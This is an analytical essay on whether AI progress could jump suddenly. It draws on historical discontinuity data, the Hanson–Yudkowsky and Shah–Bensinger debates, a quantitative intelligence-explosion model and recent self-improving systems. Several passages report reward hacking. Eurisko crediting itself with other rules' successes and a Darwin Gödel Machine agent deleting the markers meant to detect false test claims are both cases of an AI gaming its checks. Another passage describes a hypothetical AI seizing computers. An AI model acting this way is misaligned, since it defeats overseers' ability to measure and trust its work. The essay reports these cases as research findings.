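| Event | What jumped | Size by AI Impacts' measure (years) | Size on an exponential trend (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
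| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | tallest structure | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | power per weight of explosive | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 | 200 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 | 12 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 | 28 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | ship size | 400 | 400 |
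| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | 100 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | 227 | 60 |
| New superconductor, 1987 | highest working temperature | 140 | 33 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest span | 132 | 54 |

Half of the ten jumps are well under a century when measured against an exponential trend, but all are more than ten years. So the evidence that technologies sometimes jump by a decade or more is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hundred-year jumps.

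Even in a sample chosen for its jumps, large, clear jumps accounted for an average of only 14% of a trend's total progress, or 38% in trends that had at least one. This supports Hanson's view that most progress doesn't come from such jumps, although the 14% excludes smaller and less certain ones.

### What the large jumps had in common

Several of the jumps happened when a new kind of device crossed a threshold. An intercontinental missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The previous speed record for carrying a weapon across was under 300 knots, so the first missile with enough range was bound to break it by a huge margin. Anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this.

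The first transatlantic telegraph cable also had to reach all the way across the ocean before it was any use. It took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A ship took more than a week to cross, but it would have delivered a message of over 1,400 words sooner than the cable. AI Impacts measured the time to send a 140-character message, and might have found no jump at all if it had used long letters instead.

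Nuclear weapons combined a threshold with a new source of energy. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were around 4,500 times as powerful. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Power per unit of weight matters because a bomber can carry only so much, but a government with plenty of bombers might care more about cost.

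Jumps were most common in what Grace calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are good to have but aren't the product's main purpose. The 16 trends of this type averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, including doubtful ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as the cotton a worker could clean in a day, and none of them had a large jump. This fits Christiano's argument about crowded fields, because people work hardest on what they most want. But six trends is a small sample, and AI benchmarks could belong in either group.

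Some famous inventions caused no clear jump. US deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin came into wide use. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but two obscure earlier gins may have made much bigger advances.

### Jumps in spending

A jump can also happen because someone spends far more than anyone had before. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) leaves out many ship and building records for this reason. Their builders had the money and desire to make something enormous, and could use existing methods and materials. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed new science but also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had previously spent on explosives research.

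The jumps are still real, but this criticism changes what they imply for AI. A forecaster can ask directly whether anyone could suddenly outspend the leading labs. A commenter on Nuño Sempere's *a prior for technological discontinuities* asked this when the biggest AI projects cost about $100 million. A secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might have cost $1 trillion over five years, which is 10,000 times as much, or a little over 13 doublings. The compute used in the largest training runs had recently been doubling about every 3.4 months, so the secret project would have been slightly less than four years ahead.

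If compute grew 3.5-fold a year instead, the same project would be about seven years ahead, still short of AI Impacts' ten-year cutoff. Labs now spend so much that a 10,000-fold leap is no longer possible. A sudden jump in AI would therefore probably have to come from a better method or from crossing a threshold, as missiles did.

### What followed the jumps

Grace found a sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and rose by 5.7 kelvin a year after the 1987 discovery. The airspeed record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, and began rising by 129 miles per hour a year around the time of a 1956 flight by a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2.

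Of the 20 trends with a jump of some kind, about 70% also had a change of pace that coincided with one. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the link may come from the method, since sparse records can make bursts look like jumps.

Other jumps led to a plateau. Egyptians built five successively taller pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The *Great Eastern* remained the largest ship ever built for about forty years, and the Paris Gun's altitude record stood for 24 years. Grace doesn't count the plateaus, but in these three cases the builders pushed one quantity far beyond what was useful to most other people. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

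Korzekwa argues that the first version of a technology is usually almost useless and that improvement then comes quickly. Not every technology has this rapid phase. Computer chips, for example, kept to a smooth trend through several changes in the underlying technology. If AI follows the usual pattern, a breakthrough will start as an unimpressive demonstration and the burst of progress will come later, as it did with neural networks on graphics cards.

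### A less selective count

Sempere tried to correct for AI Impacts' choice of trends. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, including candles, condoms and rockets, read a little about each and judged whether it had ever jumped. He decided that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps "big", a rate of 24% across the 50 technologies.

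Sempere guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or roughly one in ten of the 50 technologies. In a reply that partly checked this guess, AI Impacts said it had already studied seven of the technologies he considered plausibly big jumps and had found a large, clear jump in three. At that rate, about five of the 12 would show such a jump, which is also one in ten of the 50.

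The agreement is encouraging, but the figure is still imprecise. Sempere relied on his own judgement, and his categories range from "robotics", which covers many technologies that could each have jumped, to "condoms", which covers one. He raised the chance to 30% for AI based on his experience as a forecaster, not on a calculation.

### Whether unrelated inventions are evidence about AI

In September 2021, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, and Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about whether such counts should influence forecasts at all. They were discussing the extreme case where AI suddenly goes from relatively unimpressive to vastly superhuman.

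Shah started from the record of past technologies. If about one technology in twenty had an enormous effect as soon as it appeared, someone who knows nothing else about a new technology should give it a 5% chance of doing the same. Details about the technology can change that estimate. For example, if it has a feature that is ten times as common among technologies that jump as among those that don't, the chance rises to about 34%. Shah saw no such feature in AI, so he stayed near 5%.

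Bensinger replied with a thought experiment. Aliens tell people in 1800 that entirely new physics will one day allow bombs that can destroy a city, and someone asks whether such a bomb might destroy the whole Earth. The answer depends on how the bomb works, so Bensinger thought even a little uncertain reasoning about physics would be more useful than any amount of history about ships and steam engines. He sees AI the same way, because general intelligence has already let one species take over the world. He compared relying on the record of other technologies to worrying that most shops don't sell books when you already know you are in a bookshop.

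Shah agreed that "entirely new physics" would be a good reason to move away from 5%. So he and Bensinger both accept that a new kind of technology justifies a different estimate, but they disagree about whether advanced AI will be one. Shah thinks it will probably be a larger version of existing systems, while Bensinger thinks it may work quite differently.

The age of the Sun is an example of good evidence for a new kind of thing. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that a Sun heated by its own gravitational collapse could have shone for only tens of millions of years. Geologists had evidence that the Earth was much older. Someone who accepted both findings could have inferred that the Sun had an unknown and far more powerful source of energy, decades before anyone could build an atomic bomb.

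AI has a weaker clue of this sort. A child learns to talk from many millions of words, while the leading language models train on trillions. As Byrnes argues, this suggests that a much more efficient way of learning exists, but it doesn't show that the first program to use it would be powerful.

Lasers show why this last step matters. In a reply to readers of *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa argued that the laser's advantage over other lights was at least as big as the atomic bomb's over other explosives. Yet the first laser wasn't very useful. Lasers were cheap to try out, so nobody had to make the first one practical. The Hiroshima bomb contained roughly a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, so there was good reason not to build weak prototypes first. A reader objected that physics alone explained the difference, since even a crude, inefficient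 bomb was far more powerful than any earlier explosive.

Korzekwa's comparison is a problem for Bensinger's argument because it suggests that the effect of a first version depends on the cost of experiments as well as on how the technology works. AI researchers can test a new method cheaply on small models, which makes AI more like the laser. The exception would be a method that shows no promise until someone spends a lot on training.

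Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised another objection to Bensinger's argument. Many start-ups can plausibly explain how some fact of physics or engineering will let them transform an industry, but very few succeed. Anyone who gives AI more than a 5% chance of a sudden leap on such grounds needs a reason not to give every such start-up the same chance. Bensinger can answer that human intelligence proves that general intelligence is possible. Most start-ups have no comparable proof, but the existence of human intelligence doesn't show how suddenly AI will reach general intelligence.

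Shah's argument also has a weak point in its choice of 5%. When Sempere brought up his 24%, Shah called it a reasonable estimate of the chance that a technology makes a big jump at some point in its history, but he gave several reasons for a much lower figure in this case. The jump would have to come at one particular time, when AI was near human level, and be far larger than most of those on Sempere's list. AI research was also already sixty years old and well funded, and nobody could point to a specific discovery that would cause the jump.

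The first reason makes a big difference. Sempere estimated that a technology that ever has a large, clear jump has about a 1% chance of one in any given year. If one in ten technologies ever has such a jump, a given technology's chance of one in a particular decade is about 1%. For AI, he chose a 30% chance that it ever has a jump and, if it does, a 2% chance in any given year, which together give about 5% per decade.

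Shah also reviewed each of Sempere's 12 big jumps. He accepted nuclear weapons and printing, and thought rockets and aluminium might well count. He excluded most of the others, for instance because few people had previously been trying to improve the quantity. His reasons are sensible, but he gave them after seeing the list, and a less sceptical person could have kept more of the jumps. The historical rate therefore depends on judgement too, though less than Bensinger's approach does.

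Progress since 2021 favours Shah on the main disagreement. Language models have gone from writing passable paragraphs to proving major theorems while still using the transformer, and each strong model has usually followed a slightly weaker one. If that continues until AI can do nearly all intellectual work, Bensinger's comparison with new physics will have been wrong.

It would count against Shah's view if language models didn't approach an important ability that people learn easily, however much compute the models used. So would a new method from a small team that overtook the leading models across many tasks within months, with no weaker version beforehand. A random sample of well-funded technologies could test Shah's starting figure, which would be too low if many of them had jumped in ways that people cared about.

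### Hanson's citation test

In 2018, Hanson proposed checking whether machine learning's citations are unusually concentrated in a few papers, which avoids comparing AI with pyramids and telegraphs. Most disciplines have the same citation curve once citations are adjusted for field and year. It is close to a lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the citation counts form a bell curve.

Citations that follow a lognormal curve can be more or less concentrated. The top 1% of papers receive about 11% of all citations if the natural logarithms of the citation counts have a standard deviation of 1.1, and about 23% if it is 1.6. Nobody appears to have published the comparison for machine learning, although the data have long been available.

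An ordinary result would be weak evidence for Hanson, because researchers tend to cite papers that already have many citations, which could produce similar citation curves in fields with lumpy progress and fields with smooth progress. Hanson recognised a version of this problem. If a paper's citations depend only on its rank within its field, the best paper gets the same share whether it is slightly better than the rest or a thousand times better. He thought this unlikely and wanted evidence that fields differ in lumpiness.

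An unusual result would be hard to interpret too, because papers also collect citations by introducing a tool that everyone uses. The papers on the transformer and on Adam, the training algorithm behind AdamW, are both among the most cited in machine learning. But Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of less than 2 for AdamW and estimated a gain in the hundreds for the transformer at large scale.

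Hanson later suggested that the value of patents might be more directly relevant, but AI companies keep many of their methods secret and publish others without patenting them. A better test would be to measure the compute-equivalent gain from each paper in a random sample of machine learning papers, at several scales, and calculate how much of the total came from the top few.

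## The argument that a breakthrough could let a system improve its own code

Counts of past jumps and citations are based on research done by people, so they may not predict progress well in a field whose inventions can do research themselves. A breakthrough in such a field could matter far more than its immediate performance gain suggests, because it could change how quickly every later advance arrives.

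The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in the 1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better ones. In an earlier version, Good (1962) started with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's potential would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the baby Newton machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

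Yudkowsky developed the argument in a blog debate with Hanson in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He wrote that natural selection slowly improved brains, and brains built up science and technology, but nobody could use that knowledge to redesign the brain. An AI could use what it learned to redesign itself. For example, if it invented a better way to store and retrieve memories, it could install the new algorithm and do its next research with a better memory.

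Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting interest. A $100 bond that pays 10% a year earns $300 over 30 years if the owner spends the interest, but about $1,645 if the owner uses it to buy more bonds. He didn't think such a simple formula would describe a real AI, but he thought a system feeding its output back into itself would almost certainly either stall or improve very quickly, and that progress at a pace familiar to people was very unlikely.

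Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's summary of the version that begins with a breakthrough. A small team with few resources finds one big innovation in AI architecture and applies it to its own system, and the two together then improve very quickly. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

- A discovery produces a system that can do AI research.
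- The system can improve its own design.
- Each improvement makes the next one easier.
- Nothing outside the software limits the loop.

### What Hanson and others dispute

Hanson doubted that a discovery would be enough to produce such a system. He imagined a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve each other, and continue in private until it can take over most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience in San Francisco. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools hadn't made the team radically better even at building tools. Hanson thought this was because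 most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count, because a mouse helps a programmer edit text but doesn't change the programmer's brain. The distinction is fair, but it applies only once a system is good at research, and Hanson's objection is about how a system gets that good. A new architecture might need years of refinement first, as the steam locomotive did. In that case, the refinements would deserve as much credit as the discovery for starting the loop.

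A system that can do research may still struggle to improve itself. Yudkowsky argued that human thinking has so many obvious flaws that an AI could get well past human level just by correcting them. He guessed that scientists would think at least a thousand times faster if they never chased red herrings, clung to silly ideas or went to the bathroom. Hanson replied that noticing a flaw doesn't mean knowing how to build something better, just as he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

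Neural networks make it harder for a system to improve its own code than it looked in 2008. Most of a language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, which nobody can edit like ordinary code. An AI can rewrite the program that trains its successor, but someone still has to run the training. However, the AI doesn't need to understand every weight, because it could improve the networks by trial and error, as human researchers have for years.

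The claim that each improvement makes the next one easier is the most disputed. Hanson pointed out that an economy contains many things that speed each other up, yet the total usually grows at a steady exponential rate. Anyone can pick two of these things, leave out diminishing returns and get a formula that goes to infinity. AI Impacts similarly argues that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate anything.

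In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson argues that dozens of factors in growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but growth has sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. AI that can alter its own design would be just one more such factor. But Hanson also thinks those three changes came mainly from better ways to share innovations, which rather weakens his case, because AI systems can copy what they learn exactly and with almost no effort.

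In a 2006 mailing-list message, *Two draft papers*, Hanson observed that people share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with each other, yet most innovation comes from ideas that pass between people. A lone AI would therefore need an enormous advantage to outpace everyone else. This is a good argument against one small system beating the world, but it has less force against a company running a million copies of a system, since the copies would form a research community of their own.

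Yudkowsky's evidence against steep diminishing returns came from evolution. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and evolution didn't slow down as it approached human intelligence. *New report*, which summarises his 2013 paper on the subject, adds that brains probably grew because better wiring made extra brain tissue more valuable. But natural selection tries small random changes and has no shortage of generations, so its record is weak evidence about how soon researchers will use up their best ideas.

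Hanson and Yudkowsky also had different sizes of explosion in mind. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky answered that he expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI could build molecular machinery. He said his argument would work just as well if the explosion took two years.

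Finally, limited hardware might hold the loop back. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a modest cluster that suddenly got far more hardware by renting it or breaking into poorly defended computers. He guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make such an AI only ten times faster at improving itself, which would still be a large speedup. The leading developers of 2026 already use enormous data centres, so they have much less room for such a jump. A small team with an unusually efficient method could still make one, which is the case that worries Byrnes.

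### A model with one important number

AI Impacts wrote that it would take the feedback argument more seriously if quantitative models suggested very fast growth. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a quantitative model. The model starts when AI can do all the work of AI research, and assumes that compute stays fixed from then on.

Let A be the level of the software, meaning how much research the AI systems can do each month on the available chips. Let E be all the research that anyone has done so far. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times A doubles for each doubling of E. With suitable units, the whole model is two lines:

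A = E^r

growth of E per month = A

To double A, the AI systems have to multiply E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, while the systems doing it have become twice as productive. Dividing one by the other gives the length of each doubling compared with the last:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

At r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much and takes 1.35 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

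| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 32-fold gain | Time for a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 31 months | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 months | 53 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |

When r is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, about nine months at r = 1.2. This can't happen in reality, because software can get only so much out of a fixed set of chips, and r has to fall towards zero as researchers approach that limit. Forethought sees no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability. It expects training the first fully automated researchers to take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which would leave a lot of room for improvement.

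The model partly supports Yudkowsky's claim that a self-improving system must either stall or race ahead. Steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, and nothing obvious would keep it there. But if r is close to 1, the pace changes slowly. After ten doublings, when the software is already a thousand times better, the next doubling takes about twice as long as the first if r is 0.9, and about half as long if r is 1.1. Progress could therefore look fairly steady over the whole range that people care about, even though the formula implies that it must eventually stall or race ahead.

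### Which breakthroughs could cause a runaway

Suppose r is 0.7, software has been doubling every month, and someone makes a discovery that multiplies A by ten. Later ideas are as hard to find as before, but the AI systems now search for them ten times faster, so the next doubling takes three days. Each doubling after that still takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so the ninth takes about a month, as doublings did before the discovery.

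The discovery would start the loop from a higher level without making it run away, but it would still cause a large burst. The first eight doublings would take less than three months instead of 28 months, and would multiply the original tenfold gain by another 256. During those months, people might find it very hard to distinguish this burst from an explosion that would continue.

By contrast, a discovery that raised r from 0.7 to 1.2 might bring no immediate gain and not look impressive on a benchmark, but each later doubling would take less time than the one before. A new kind of learning algorithm could raise r this way if it opened up many untried ideas. So could a reliable way to predict from tiny experiments what will work in large systems.

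Third, a discovery can matter by letting AI replace human researchers. A fixed number of people add to E at a constant rate, however good the software gets. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as long as the last, so progress slows unless more people join the field. If AI replaces them, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, even though r and the difficulty of finding ideas are unchanged.

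The tasks that people still have to do limit how much AI can speed up research. If those tasks make up a tenth of the work, and the rest can't go ahead without them, research can become at most ten times faster, even if AI does its share instantly. Going beyond that limit depends on automating the last few tasks that AI can't do, such as judging which results are worth pursuing. A single discovery might make that possible, but so might a series of ordinary improvements.

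### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human effort has grown. If efficiency doubled three times while the total research effort doubled twice, r was 1.5. The table shows the central estimates that Forethought collected. Epoch AI produced all but the last.

| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
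| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought calculated the last figure itself and recommends treating it with particular caution. It divided Sherry and Thompson's median improvement for problems with a billion items, 28% a year, by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7% a year.

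Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these areas. Even there, the estimate of r ranges from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. If newcomers were on average less productive than existing researchers, effort grew more slowly than the headcount and the true r was higher. Forethought also reports a preliminary Epoch AI analysis suggesting that r is at least as high for language models as for vision.

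It then adjusted these figures twice. Better ways of using a trained model might double r, and so might abilities that efficiency measurements don't capture, so the paper's best guess became 1 to 4. Holding compute fixed would make research harder, so the paper lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2. These are informed guesses, and the final range includes both a clear fizzle and a clear explosion. A 32-fold gain would take two and a half years at the low end and less than three months at the high end.

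The starting pace is uncertain too. Forethought estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. The compute needed to train a leading model was enough to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of work to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, at least until the software needed less compute to run.

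Even a fizzle could bring rapid progress. At r = 0.7, starting from a doubling time of one month, the software would become about 30 times better within a year. Forethought compares this to the total yearly improvement in leading AI systems in 2025, including gains from more and better chips. This would happen when AI could already do all of AI research.

### Whether experiments would hold it back

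All these estimates of r come from a period when compute was growing quickly. AI researchers learn what works by training models, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may have come from having more chips to experiment on. If the supply of chips stopped growing, a million automated researchers might spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

Forethought gives several replies. Better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments each month. Researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could check each experiment for bugs before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. Some improvements, such as better instructions or tools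 for a finished model, need little compute to test.

The first reply works only if experiments can stay the same size. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, thousands of researchers could each run GPT-3-sized experiments, but they might learn little about much larger systems. Developers will want to test the most capable model their chips can train, so an experiment that has to use most of a data centre will still use most of it after the software improves. Better software then improves these experiments without letting developers run more of them.

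Small experiments have also been poor at identifying scale-dependent innovations, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the efficiency gains since 2012. A lab restricted to small models could easily have discarded such methods.

The system might still have kept the transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues saw its advantage grow across a series of quite small models. Comparing trends instead of single results may therefore reveal much of what individual small experiments miss, though each trend takes many training runs to establish.

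In 2025, Forethought suggested investigating whether advances like the transformer had depended on growing compute. It later estimated that, with compute fixed, the efficiency of language models would have doubled only a little over half as fast. If r for image recognition shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 1.4 to about 0.75. This calculation is rough because it mixes results from language and vision, but it shows that a plausible correction is large enough to bring r below 1, where progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

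Training a leading model can take months, and the next round of research can't use the model until training is finished. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a system with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. If the first run took two months and each later one took a third as long as the last, all the runs together would take three months.

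*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this delay as central. It defines the generation time as the time needed to go once around the loop, and argues that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. That makes a true runaway harder to get than models like Forethought's suggest. But growth can still be faster than exponential without a runaway. If each generation took a month, and the first six improved the software by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, the software would be about two million times better after six months.

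Software is also only one of the possible loops. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, call it the classic scenario and identify two others, in which AI also improves chip technology or chip production. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for the historical returns to hardware research and about 5 for graphics cards, well above the figures for most software. Each cycle of these loops takes much longer because it requires building factories, but compute would no longer be fixed, so software progress that had stalled might resume.

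### Programs that have rewritten code

Programs that improve their own code have existed for over forty years. The simplest is an optimising compiler, which translates programs into faster versions and can be run on its own code. Yudkowsky used this in the 2008 debate as an example of self-improvement that stalls. The compiler speeds up once, perhaps by 50%, and never improves again, because running faster doesn't help it find new optimisations.

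Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, developed Eurisko around 1980. The program stored its rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases, in the same form as the things it reasoned about, so it could test and alter them and write new ones. Lenat used it to design fleets for a science-fiction war game and won a national tournament in 1981, then won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the game's rules.

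Lenat sorted through Eurisko's results himself between runs and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory. The program could change its rules but not his judgement of which results were worth keeping. It also found ways to cheat. One rule earned a high rating by listing itself as a discoverer of other rules' successes. In Yudkowsky's account, Eurisko's early changes helped it make a few more, and then the process stalled. Lenat concluded that programs needed far more knowledge of the world and spent most of the rest of his career writing it down for them. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) complained that, as far as the poster knew, nobody had ever reproduced his results.

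Language models gave this kind of program a much better source of ideas. In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses its Gemini models to rewrite programs. A person supplies some working code and an automatic way to score it. Gemini suggests changes, a computer runs each new version, and the system keeps the best ones as starting points for more changes. During a run, the system can change the code and sometimes the instructions to Gemini, but not the scoring method or Gemini's weights.

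AlphaEvolve found a 23% speedup for one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The faster training is a real but small case of AI helping to build its own successor. Developers would need about 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time. AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a computer can score the answer, and each run stops being useful when Gemini can't produce anything that scores better.

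Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine the same month. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's older idea of a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are not feasible for practical software, so the newer system tests each change instead.

The system begins with a programming agent, which is a language model plus the code that gives it instructions and tools. The agent studies its own failures on a set of programming problems and edits its code. The system archives every version that still works, and can build a new version from any of them. Over 80 rounds, the share of real software bugs that the best agent could fix on one test rose from 20% to 50%. On a second test, covering several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

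Most of the changes were sensible engineering. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace single passages, and to try several solutions and pick the best. The researchers ran a version in which the part that made the changes never improved. It did worse, so the self-improvement helped. But the language model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the tests, and the rules for choosing parents never changed.

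The best agent performed about as well as the best hand-designed open-source agents. The week before the paper came out, Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, that fixed about 73% of the bugs on the same benchmark with only two simple tools. Training a better network had therefore achieved more than rewriting the code around an older one. The two approaches can work together, and the researchers found that their agent's improvements also helped other language models.

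Like Eurisko, the Darwin Gödel Machine cheated. The researchers asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims. A self-improving system needs a measure of whether a change is an improvement. If it can alter or exploit that measure, its scores can rise while its ability stays the same.

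In 2026 some of the same researchers extended the design with what they call hyperagents. The procedure that proposes changes is now part of the program that the system can edit, so the system can also improve how it makes changes. The system made progress on tasks outside programming, such as judging research papers, and some of what it learned about making changes carried over to new tasks. Its language model still didn't change, and people chose the tests.

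Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, is closer to ordinary AI research. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text. In about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Although Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, together these changes cut the time needed to train a somewhat larger model to GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Their success on the larger model is some evidence that small experiments can be useful. But the agent was improving a much weaker model than the one it ran on, so it did not get better at research.

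Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* described much the same division of labour around the end of 2025, with AI writing the code and people setting the goals, designing the experiments and deciding which changes counted as progress. It quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said the company had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". To complete the loop, a system has to help train a more capable successor that then does the next round of research. Only a few companies can afford to do that with the strongest models, and their research has already begun to speed up.

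## Why AI progress sped up after 2024

AI systems have improved faster since 2024 than they did before. People who stress breakthroughs can attribute this to reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, while people who think compute sets the pace can point to the money that AI companies have raised. AI may also have begun to speed up its own development. More than one of these explanations could be right, because progress seems to have sped up twice, first in 2024 across the leading companies and again since late 2025. Outside researchers have examined the second speedup closely only at Anthropic.

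### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, introduced its best-known measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It hires skilled people to do a set of tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people needed. In a simple form, the curve is:

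chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate is 50%. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI runs, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a two-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone who already knows the project could. The test tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, unlike most office work.

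METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

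Both sets of tasks show growth speeding up, but the size of the change is uncertain. Changing the tasks alone shortened the most recent doubling time by almost a fifth, raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

The models have since become too capable for the test to measure reliably. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were still improving quickly but getting harder to measure.

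Critics doubt that the measure describes real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks at those companies. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. These data are a good reason not to use the horizon to forecast when AI will replace employees. They are weaker evidence on whether progress sped up in 2024, because they begin later.

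### Epoch AI's index

A single benchmark soon becomes too easy, so Epoch AI combines nearly 40 of them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability A, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s that reflects how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is:

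score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (A − D)))

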